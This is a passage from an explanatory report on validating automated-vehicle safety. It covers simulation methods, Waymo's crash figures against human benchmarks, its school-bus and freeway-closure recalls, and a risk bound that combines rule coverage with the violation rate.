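A sample full of dangerous situations can mislead if it isn't weighted by how often each situation occurs on the road. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a backup braking system in simulation. When the vehicle ahead braked, the system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But these simulations included only 18 cases that needed no braking, and the system braked in four of them, so the 95 percent interval for its rate of needless braking runs from about 6 to 48 percent. In a second set, with road users crossing the car's path, the system braked in 1.12 percent of the 71,497 cases that needed no braking, but missed 24 percent of the avoidable collisions. None of these figures is a rate per kilometre, because the experimenters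 chose the mix of situations.

Subset simulation, which Åsljung also studied, estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. The computer runs 1,000 random encounters, keeps the 100 that came closest to a collision, makes small changes to them to create another 1,000 that are at least as dangerous, and repeats the process. If each stage keeps the worst 10 percent and a tenth of the runs in the sixth stage are collisions, the collision probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Reducing the error to 10 percent takes at least 30,000 runs in total, and more in practice because the runs in each stage resemble the ones they were made from.

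In Åsljung's test, with an adaptive cruise control system and simulated cut-ins, every measure of danger he tried gave a result fairly close to the true failure rate. The measure matters less here than in extreme value theory because it only has to put the runs in the right order. But if it ranks one kind of encounter too low, the search may abandon that kind early and miss any collisions it would have led to.

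### Searching for failures without estimating their frequency

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a car to fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn rewards. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The software controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. It lost points for each unlikely action, and at least 10,000 points if the simulation ended without a collision, so its best strategy was to cause a collision through the most ordinary behaviour possible.

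The software learned to make the pedestrian walk into the side of the car. It also tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. In a version with two cars and two pedestrians, the leading car usually stopped well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then came too close to it.

Corso and colleagues changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They trained the software with each reward and sampled 1,000 sequences of actions from each version. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions under the original reward, but it had behaved improperly in all of those under the new one, usually for more than a quarter of the simulation. In one of these, sensor errors caused the car to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping. A second change to the reward gave extra points for collisions unlike those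 already found.

The new reward suits a search for violations, but it discards collisions in which the car followed the rules and still hit someone. Those collisions reduce rule coverage. A developer interested in both can run both searches and sort the results by whether the car broke a rule.

Neither search gives a failure probability. If the software finds 50 separate ways for the car to fail, each with a probability of one in a billion per encounter, the car's failure probability is at least one in 20 million per encounter. It could be much higher, because the search may have missed other ways to fail. The share of the software's attempts that end in a collision doesn't measure this probability either, because it rises as the software gets better at causing collisions.

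Learned traffic can produce an estimate if engineers know how likely both the learning software and real road users are to take each action. For each step, they divide the real probability by the software's, then multiply these ratios to get an importance-sampling weight. Errors multiply too, so if the model of real behaviour overstates the probability by 10 percent at each of 20 steps, the weight is too large by a factor of 6.7.

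Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, note that many simulators don't provide such probabilities and that camera and laser-scanner errors are too complex to specify directly. They therefore run the simulation several times, record how far the car's estimate of its surroundings differs from the truth, and fit a model to these differences. This makes the search practical, but the model contains only the kinds of error that the simulator produced.

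### Traffic data and the fidelity of the simulator

In the cut-in example, the estimated failure rate depends on the figure of one short gap in 10,000 cut-ins. If the real figure is three in 10,000, the car fails three times as often as estimated, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. Measuring the figure to within 10 percent takes 100 short gaps, which requires recording a million cut-ins. At one cut-in every 17 km, the rate in the European highway data cited earlier, that means 17 million km of recordings. The recordings can come from any vehicles, so developers can share them, but drivers may behave differently around a driverless car.

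The simulator also has to be accurate in the situations that importance sampling oversamples, where there is the least real data to check it against. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s and stops after 25 m, just short of an obstacle. If the real car brakes at only 7.6 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s, or about 16 km/h. This 5 percent error in braking force would hardly show in ordinary driving, where the car seldom brakes at full force.

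In their 2025 review, Betschinske and colleagues conclude that models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not yet accurate enough to fully replace real tests. Companies commonly replay recorded sensor data through new software, which avoids some of this problem. This works only while the hardware stays the same, because a sensor's resolution, its position and even the car's vibration can change what it records. In 2021, the car-parts supplier ZF announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details or validation.

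Replay is also weaker when the new software drives differently from the old. If the new version brakes earlier, for example, the recorded cars don't react, so after a few seconds the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

Engineers can estimate the failure rate for a whole domain by multiplying the hourly frequency of each type of encounter by its simulated failure probability, then adding the results. Any type missing from the list is treated as perfectly safe. The estimate also depends on the car behaving similarly between the values tested within each type. Betschinske and colleagues cite research showing that it doesn't always do so, and a survey that found no method of guaranteeing that it will.

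### Logic errors and missing specifications

Some faults produce no near misses. Foretellix's *Estimating the residual risk of ADAS / AV*, a blog post from a company that sells testing software, gives the example of a car that fails to brake for a cyclist only if the cyclist appears within a few seconds of the switch from manual to automatic driving. The car may brake correctly for thousands of other cyclists, at every speed and distance, but those results provide no evidence about the fault because the software takes a different path through its code. A curve fitted to the car's near misses will not predict the failure, and distance to the cyclist cannot guide a search towards the switch.

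Missing specifications are even harder. The post's example is a tsunami, which the developers never thought of and a simulator won't include unless somebody adds it. A missing rule is also a gap in rule coverage, so even a perfect estimate of the violation rate would not reflect it.

Foretellix proposes to estimate the remaining risk from unexpected bugs using the bugs that testers have found recently. The testers search until they find few new bugs. They then take the bugs from the last two weeks, estimate how often each would have caused harm and how severe the harm would have been, add up the results, and multiply the total "by some healthy factor".

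That factor matters more than any other part of the calculation. Suppose the bugs found in the last two weeks would have caused one injury per 10 million km. If they accounted for half of the risk present when those two weeks began, the remaining bugs would also cause one injury per 10 million km, and the right factor is 1. If they accounted for only 5 percent, the remaining bugs would cause 19 injuries over the same distance, and the right factor is 19. Nobody knows which is closer, because a low rate of discovery can mean either that few bugs remain or that the testers have run out of ideas.

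If the test driving were representative, no factor would be needed, because reasoning like Good and Turing's would apply to bugs. Two new bugs in the last million km would then suggest that still-unknown bugs cause about two failures per million km. But testers hunting for bugs deliberately seek out unusual situations. This helps them find more bugs, so the rate at which they find them can't be used in this calculation.

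Testers can estimate the factor by planting bugs and counting how many of them a two-week hunt finds. Foretellix mentions this technique and says it has limitations, one of which is presumably that people can plant only the kinds of fault they can imagine. The proposal is still better than assuming the remaining risk is zero, and others can inspect the judgements it relies on. It is better suited to deciding whether to continue testing than to supporting claims about how many people a car will injure.

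### Why developers still test on the road

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed these and other ways of reducing test distances and concluded that none can fully replace field testing. None is both widely accepted and fully worked out. Even tests based on lists of scenarios rely on road data to show that the lists are complete. Betschinske and colleagues call their ratings subjective, and their main example is emergency braking. They consider splitting rates and extreme value theory especially worth developing, because both also show engineers how a system comes close to failing.

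*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) also describes road tests as indispensable for discovering unknown causes of needless braking. It proposes an automatic method to replace engineers' judgement of whether a particular braking was needless. The method compares the software's predictions with what happened next.

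A developer can run such a test without exposing anyone to needless braking. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026), new emergency-braking software ran in "shadow mode" for its first 10 million km. It recorded when it would have braked but had no control over the brakes, and experts reviewed every case twice. If a test of that length produced no needless activations, it would show with 95 percent confidence that they occur less than once per 3.3 million km, which is not enough to show that the software meets the limit of one per 7 million km. The log also omits objects that the software failed to notice.

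## What driverless fleets show about crashes and broken rules

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than 40 times as far as the emergency-braking software ran in shadow mode. That is far enough for analysts to count injury crashes directly instead of inferring them from near misses or simulation. Waymo publishes its crash figures beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same places, but it does not publish how often its cars break traffic rules. The evidence on rule-breaking comes from recall filings, regulators and school districts, and is much patchier.

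### Crashes compared with the human benchmark

Waymo gives each result as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided. The approximate counts below are calculated from those two figures, and the intervals leave out any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
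| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

The percentages for each city imply that two of the three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. An exact Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77, so the reduction compared with human drivers could be as low as 85 percent, which would still be large.

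In its previous release, through March 2026, Waymo reported 220.6 million miles, with 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes. Those figures also imply three serious crashes, against about 50 expected. Waymo therefore recorded no new serious crashes over the next 50.7 million miles, while the expected number rose by about eight. The count could still rise, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as "unknown" until it has the police report. If two crashes marked "unknown" turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 91 percent.

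Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted in Waymo's (2026) account of the March figures, thinks the consistency across cities supports the conclusions. But the reduction in injury crashes through June was larger in San Francisco (90 percent) than in Los Angeles (65 percent).

### How the benchmark works

Waymo calculates the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of total driving in the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crowded districts have more crashes than quiet ones, so Waymo also weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there.

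Without San Francisco, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 73 percent instead of 82 percent. The human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The San Francisco area accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 54 percent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers.

The benchmark and Waymo's rate both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022, US police reported 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would make its cars look about 1.8 times as bad as they are.

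NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo allows for this by raising the injury crash rate for human drivers, in effect dividing it by 0.68. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. The 32 percent is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities. But Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, and those reductions are at least as large.

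### Objections to the comparison

A robotaxi on its way to a pickup has no one inside to injure, so empty trips lower its injury rate even if it drives no more safely. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags inflate whether or not the car is empty. Since the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent, empty cars probably explain little of the result.

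A harder objection to answer is that the average driver is a low standard, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's researchers compared its software with a sober, attentive driver in the Chandler replays, but they can't make the same comparison for crash rates because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average injury rate (an invented figure), the 82 percent reduction would shrink to 64 percent. The age of human drivers' cars matters less. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

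The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for time of day either. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison overstates Waymo's safety if its cars do a smaller share of their driving then than other cars do, and understates it if they do a larger share.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them. It has a good reason, since police records don't list untouched vehicles. But leaving them out also excludes the kind of crash that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas worried about, in which one car's braking makes two others collide behind it.

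Some harm involves no collision. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). The same source adds that such delays rarely appear in the federal crash reports that Waymo's figures are based on.

### Which crashes remain

Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others:

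| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Almost half of the remaining crashes are front-to-rear, which includes both hitting the car ahead and being hit from behind. An airbag inflated in the Waymo car itself in only about 13 of the 80 airbag crashes. This suggests that other drivers usually ran into the Waymo car, because an impact from behind seldom sets off the front airbags. If so, many of these crashes count against rule coverage, like the three in the Chandler replays in which the car was hit from behind.

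Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, which it considers a legal question. Its crash rate therefore reflects the total remaining risk from both broken rules and gaps in the rules, and doesn't show how much comes from each.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. RAND's figures support that decision. Even if nobody had died, Waymo would need 275 million miles, and it has driven slightly fewer.

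Up to three of the serious crashes could have been fatal:

| Fatal crashes | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

None of these upper limits is below RAND's human rate of 1.09. The comparison is rough because RAND counts deaths on all US roads, including freeways, while Waymo counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets.

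A clearer answer may come soon. A test that allows up to two deaths requires 578 million miles, and cars with a true death rate 80 percent below the human rate would pass it 87 percent of the time. At 4 million miles a week, roughly the pace Waymo reported in June 2026, the fleet would reach that distance around the end of 2027. By then, however, it would have used many versions of the software, and the result would apply to their average.

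### Crash data from other operators

Every operator of driverless cars in the US has to report crashes to NHTSA under the same order, so crash counts exist for Waymo's competitors too. Counts alone don't allow a fair comparison. NHTSA's inquiry into Avride, for example, includes 16 crashes, but calculating a crash rate would require the miles that Avride's cars drove, and comparing that rate with human drivers' would require a benchmark for the same streets.

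Raw counts also include many trivial bumps. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Counts are also harder to compare over time because NHTSA changed its reporting requirements in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). David Zuby of IIHS, a researcher on the study of humanlike errors, has praised Waymo for publishing detailed crash and mileage data and hopes other companies will do the same.

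### Stopped school buses

Waymo explained the cause of its school-bus violations in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and also to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on because their software classified them as possibly blocking it or another priority vehicle.

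The software had contained both aims for some time. According to Waymo, the trouble began with a release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and cars began to move out of the way when they should have stayed stopped. The first known case was on September 22. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo installed a fix that prevents the car from prioritizing another vehicle's progress over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last on November 14.

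If this account is complete, the order of priority was already wrong before anyone saw a violation, and a change in another part of the software exposed the error. Testing the prediction software alone might not have revealed it.

NHTSA opened a first investigation on October 17, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). After documenting 19 violations, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. In November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked Waymo whether it had done so, and also asked about a software fix (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Five of the 19 violations came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars involved in those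 five may still have been waiting for the fix.

That excuse does not apply to later cases. *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* (The Truth About Cars) reported that Austin's count was 20 by early December and that Atlanta's schools knew of at least six more by then. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) put Austin's count at 24 by mid-January.

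One of the January cases had a different cause. On January 12, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker incorrectly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this as a preliminary account. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

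NHTSA's November 2026 recall query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public version of the filing refers to "a large number of reported incidents" but hides the total. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is mildly encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

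Neither Waymo nor the regulators have published how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, so outsiders cannot calculate the probability of a violation per encounter, before or after the fix. In Austin, Waymo's cars had driven 15.8 million miles by the end of March 2026, so the 24 violations there amount to at least 1.5 per million miles. The rate during school terms must have been higher, because the mileage includes driving during holidays and before the faulty release.

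Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but Waymo gave no figures in the filing. Without them, readers can't tell whether its cars follow this rule better or worse than people do.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into freeway lanes that were closed for roadworks. The known cases in 2026 are:

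| Date | Place | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Includes US 101 near Burlingame | 8 |
| November 9 | Not stated | 3 |

Waymo described the spring cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, had not recognised the roadworks, or both.

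Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents, then recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in them. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on June 25, and all the recalled vehicles had the new software by June 29.

The autumn cases come from the next recall, which Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. They presumably include the three cars that entered a closure on US 101 on November 5, the date given in the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11 until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", and its spokesman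 said the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Waymo stressed that the US 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It also stopped freeway driving elsewhere. Until then, it had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the interim remedy is to keep them off freeways.

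These numbers don't show whether the June software helped. Waymo's cars had 13 incidents in about five weeks of spring and 11 in about six weeks of autumn, but Waymo has not published how many freeway miles they drove or how many closures they encountered in either period. Without those figures, we can't calculate a violation probability here either. The incidents also came in clusters, with the 13 in spring happening on only three days.

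### Police signals and flooded roads

Another incident in November contributed to California's ban. Highway patrol officers on Highway 280 in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that drivers have no set rule for such improvised situations. People who have never seen a traffic break stay behind the police car out of common sense. This is a fair point about the written rules of the road, but developers could easily add a rule against passing a police car that is weaving across the lanes with its lights on. Some of Hogan's other examples are harder, such as a person directing traffic who may not be a police officer, or an officer who diverts traffic onto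 a freeway the car is not allowed to use.

Waymo's recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. The car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo completed a software update on November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall.

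The San Antonio flood incident more plausibly involved a missing rule. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. Early accounts mentioned 40 mph, but that was the speed limit, and the car was going more slowly. Its sensors had worked, but on higher-speed roads the software could slow for such water without stopping. Waymo then tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, but only as an interim remedy.

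### Missing rules, wrong priorities and failed implementations

The available evidence supports the following classification, with varying confidence:

| Case | Most likely type | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, September to November 2025 | Priority conflict, set off by a change in prediction | Whether every violation had this cause |
| School bus, January 12, 2026 | Implementation failure by a remote worker | Whether the car should have trusted the answer over its own sensors |
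| Other school-bus cases after the fix | Unknown | Number and causes |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April | Implementation failure | Why the software missed the signs |
| Bay Area lane closures, May | Priority conflict, implementation failure or both | Which of Waymo's two explanations applies to which car |
| Closed lanes, October and November | Unknown | Whether the causes were the same as in spring |
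| Highway traffic break | Missing rule or implementation failure | Whether the car recognised what the police were doing |
| Officer hidden from view | Missing rule or implementation failure | Whether the software had a rule for losing sight of an officer |
| Flooded road | Missing rule | Whether a general rule about hazards already required a stop |

The priority conflicts are the hardest to assign to one of the two measures. Texas law requires a driver to stay stopped, so a car that drives on violates a rule set based on the law. But if Waymo's priorities required the car to get out of the bus's way, the car did what its developers specified, and the fault is in Waymo's rule set. Outsiders can't tell which description is right because Waymo has not published its full rule set. The practical course for a regulator is to count violations of the law and let the company work out which part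 of its system to change.

The January bus incident raises a similar question about what counts as the implementation. If the term includes only hardware and software, the car responded as designed to a person's wrong answer. But passengers and children at the bus stop are exposed to the whole service, including the people who answer the car's queries, so a violation probability that left out those people's mistakes would be too low.

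### Few crashes, many violations

Both records can be accurate because most violations hurt nobody. By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 11 injury crashes in Austin, where average drivers would have had about 53 over the same distance. If each of the 24 illegal bus passes had a one in 1,000 chance of injuring a child, together they would add 0.024 expected injuries, which is far too small to be noticeable beside the 42 crashes avoided.

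The true chance of injury could be much higher than one in 1,000. By early December 2025, the Austin and Atlanta schools had counted at least 26 illegal passes, and Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. If the 26 were a random sample, the absence of collisions would show only that, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 11 percent of such passes end in one. Regulators have good reason to act on the violations without waiting for a better estimate.

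Common situations also dominate the crash figures. Intersections account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. A car can avoid those crashes by obeying traffic lights and waiting for safe gaps, which it does thousands of times a day, and still mishandle a stopped school bus. The comparison does not measure how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, because its benchmark covers only surface streets.

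Finally, Waymo's crash rate is an average over years of driving with many software versions. Suppose one release doubled the rate of injury crashes and was used for 20 million of the 271.3 million miles before Waymo replaced it. That release would cause about 13 extra injury crashes, but the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 percent.

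## Combining the two measures in a safety argument

Waymo can count its injury crashes because its cars have already driven hundreds of millions of miles. A developer deciding whether to release a new version has no such count, but can combine rule coverage with the violation rate to put an upper limit on the total remaining risk.

### An upper limit on harm

Let H be the reference rate, v the violation rate and h the chance that a violation causes harm. Some harm would happen even if the car kept every rule, and by the definition of rule coverage its rate is (1 − C)H. Harm that happens only because the car broke a rule adds vh. This gives a bound on the total remaining risk T:

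T ≤ (1 − C)H + vh.

The true rate can be slightly lower, because breaking a rule occasionally prevents a crash. For example, a speeding car may clear a junction just before a drunk driver runs the red light, when a car keeping to the limit would have collided with him.

H has to be the number of crashed vehicles per mile, as in Waymo's benchmark, because C describes what happens when a rule-keeping car replaces one driver. Using crashes per mile would make the first term too small.

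Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, which is close to the 3.8 implied by Waymo's benchmark. The other figures are invented. C is 0.90, the car breaks a rule 20 times per million miles, and 1 percent of violations injure someone. The bound is

0.10 × 4 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

injury crashes per million miles, or 85 percent below the human rate. Perfect compliance would still leave 0.4. Raising C to 0.95 would lower the bound by 0.2, as much as eliminating every violation. But the car also has to keep the new rules. A rule that it always breaks only moves harm from the first term to the second.

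A cautious developer would use confidence limits instead of best estimates. With C at 0.85, 30 violations per million miles and a 2 percent chance of harm, both terms are 0.6 and the bound is 1.2, which is double the best estimate but still 70 percent below the human rate. If each of the three limits has 95 percent confidence, the bound has at least 85 percent confidence, because the three 5 percent error allowances add up to 15 percent.

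The average chance of harm can mislead a developer about what to fix. Suppose 19 of the 20 violations are slight speeding, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing an injury, and the other is running a red light, with an 18.1 percent chance. The average is still 1 percent. Halving the speeding lowers the bound by only 0.01, while halving the red-light running lowers it by 0.09. Developers should therefore calculate vh separately for each rule and add the results.

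### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if the car meets the same hazards as the reference drivers, and a robotaxi may meet different ones. It pulls over for passengers many times a day, and other drivers may cut in front of it more often once they learn that it always gives way. If the hazards that the rules don't cover are 25 percent more common for the robotaxi, the first term rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The second term stays the same if testers measured v and h in the traffic the car will meet.

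Keeping the rules must also create no new kind of harm, such as rear-end crashes caused by a rule to stop when in doubt. A fuller version of the bound is

T ≤ k(1 − C)H + vh + n,

where k adjusts for different hazards and n is the rate of new harm. With k at 1.25 and n at 0.1, the best estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Harms other than injury crashes, such as blocked ambulances, still need their own limit.

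Errors in counting violations can cancel when the two measures are multiplied. If reviewers notice every injury but only half of the harmless violations, they will record about 10 violations per million miles instead of 20, and about 2 percent of these will have caused an injury instead of 1 percent. The product is still 0.2. The error no longer cancels if the developer takes v from the car's log and h from another source, such as police data on human drivers who broke the same rule.

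### Which evidence lowers the bound most

The gap between 0.6 and 1.2 comes from uncertainty, so more evidence can narrow it without any change to the car. The following amounts of evidence would produce roughly the cautious limits above. The last two columns show the effect of collecting ten times as much for one estimate, if its average result stays the same:

| Estimate | Evidence behind the cautious limit | Limit with ten times as much | New bound |
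|---|---|---|---|
| Rule coverage | 135 of 150 replayed crashes avoided | 0.886 | 1.05 |
| Violation rate | 17 violations in 850,000 miles | 22.7 per million miles | 1.05 |
| Chance of harm | 6 injury crashes in 600 violations | 1.24% | 0.97 |

Evidence on the chance of harm lowers the bound most. Of the three kinds of evidence, only this one would be enough by itself to meet an acceptance criterion of one injury crash per million miles. It is also the hardest to collect. At 20 violations per million miles, a fleet needs 300 million miles to produce 6,000 violations, about 60 of which would injure someone. The developer can pool violations by older versions if they were similar, but simulation is a better source. Engineers can replay each harmless violation with other traffic and see how often it ends in a crash.

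The violation rate has to come from the current version, but a fleet of Waymo's size drives 8.5 million miles in only about two weeks. A small developer would probably do better to start with crash replays, which need no driving. But more replays reduce only the sampling error, so increasing the number from 150 to 1,500 would not correct any errors in the simulator or the reconstructions.

### The estimates as parts of a safety case

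A regulator who sees only the figure of 1.2 can't tell whether to believe it. Developers explain such figures in a safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), a paper from Waymo, quotes UL 4600's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument divides one overall claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly.

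In the example, the overall claim could be that this version, in this domain, will have at most 1.2 injury crashes per million miles. It rests on six smaller claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles | Police records and mileage estimates | Unreported crashes |
| The rules would avoid at least 85 percent of them | Crash replays | Errors in reconstruction |
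| The car breaks rules at most 30 times per million miles | Road tests and simulation | Conditions that the tests missed |
| At most 2 percent of violations injure someone | Reviewed violations, replayed in simulation | A rare but very dangerous violation |
| The car meets the same hazards as human drivers | Comparison of routes, hours and weather | Other people treating the car differently |
| Keeping the rules creates no new harm | Hazard analysis and incident reports | Harm that nobody looks for |

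Scenario coverage doesn't appear in the bound, but the third claim depends on it.

The last two claims are the easiest to leave out because they have no number attached. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* acknowledges a wider concern that safety cases tend towards confirmation bias, since their writers set out to show that a system is safe. Waymo therefore has people who did not develop the testing methods write the case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. All of them work for Waymo, so this reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it.

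The order of work also affects the argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes a habit in the car industry of assembling the safety case at the end of development. An argument written that way tends to follow whatever evidence is already available, and the paper cites earlier work linking this bias to severe incidents in aviation. It calls for developing the argument and the car together. Its model builds on three stages from earlier work by Tim Kelly: a preliminary argument once the requirements exist, an interim one after the first design and tests, and an operational one, with complete evidence, before the system enters service.

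The bound suits this approach because C doesn't depend on the car, so a developer can estimate it at the preliminary stage and work out what violation rate the finished car must achieve. If the acceptance criterion is 1.0 injury crashes per million miles and the cautious value of C is 0.85, violations may cause at most 0.4 injury crashes per million miles. If C is below 0.75, the first term alone exceeds the criterion, and the car can't meet it without better rules, however much the software improves.

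### Choosing the acceptance criterion

Safety engineers have several principles for deciding how low the rate must be. One of them, positive risk balance, requires that the new technology do less harm overall than what it replaces. An industry white paper from BMW Group and other carmakers and suppliers applies this principle by comparing automated driving with average human performance. Against a human average of 4 injury crashes per million miles, the car in the example passes easily at either 0.6 or 1.2.

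A principle from French railways requires a new system to be at least as good as comparable existing ones. If the existing system is human driving, the result is much the same. But if it is Waymo's cars, which have only about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a competitor entering the same streets would pass with its best estimate of 0.6 and fail with its cautious limit of 1.2. The principle therefore becomes stricter as the technology improves, and it is hardest on newcomers, who have the least evidence and so the widest limits.

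British safety law often requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Under this principle, a developer that has met its safety target must still adopt any further precaution unless the burden is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new rule for passing parked cars would raise C from 0.90 to 0.92. That would prevent 0.08 injury crashes per million miles, or 16 a year in a fleet that drives 200 million miles annually. If the rule only adds a few seconds to some trips, the developer should probably adopt it, even though the car was already far safer than human drivers.

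Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, describes this as a higher standard than the average driver. In the bound, the higher standard changes the acceptance criterion but not H. If careful and competent drivers had half the average crash rate (an invented figure), the criterion would be 2 crashes per million miles, but C would still be the share of all human crashes that the rules avoid.

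The department decided against a numerical target. It expects early British fleets to be too small for statistically significant results, local crash data to be unreliable in some regions, and crash counts to arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car. It proposes to judge behaviour instead, such as vehicle control, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. It reasons that if each car behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and roads will become safer.

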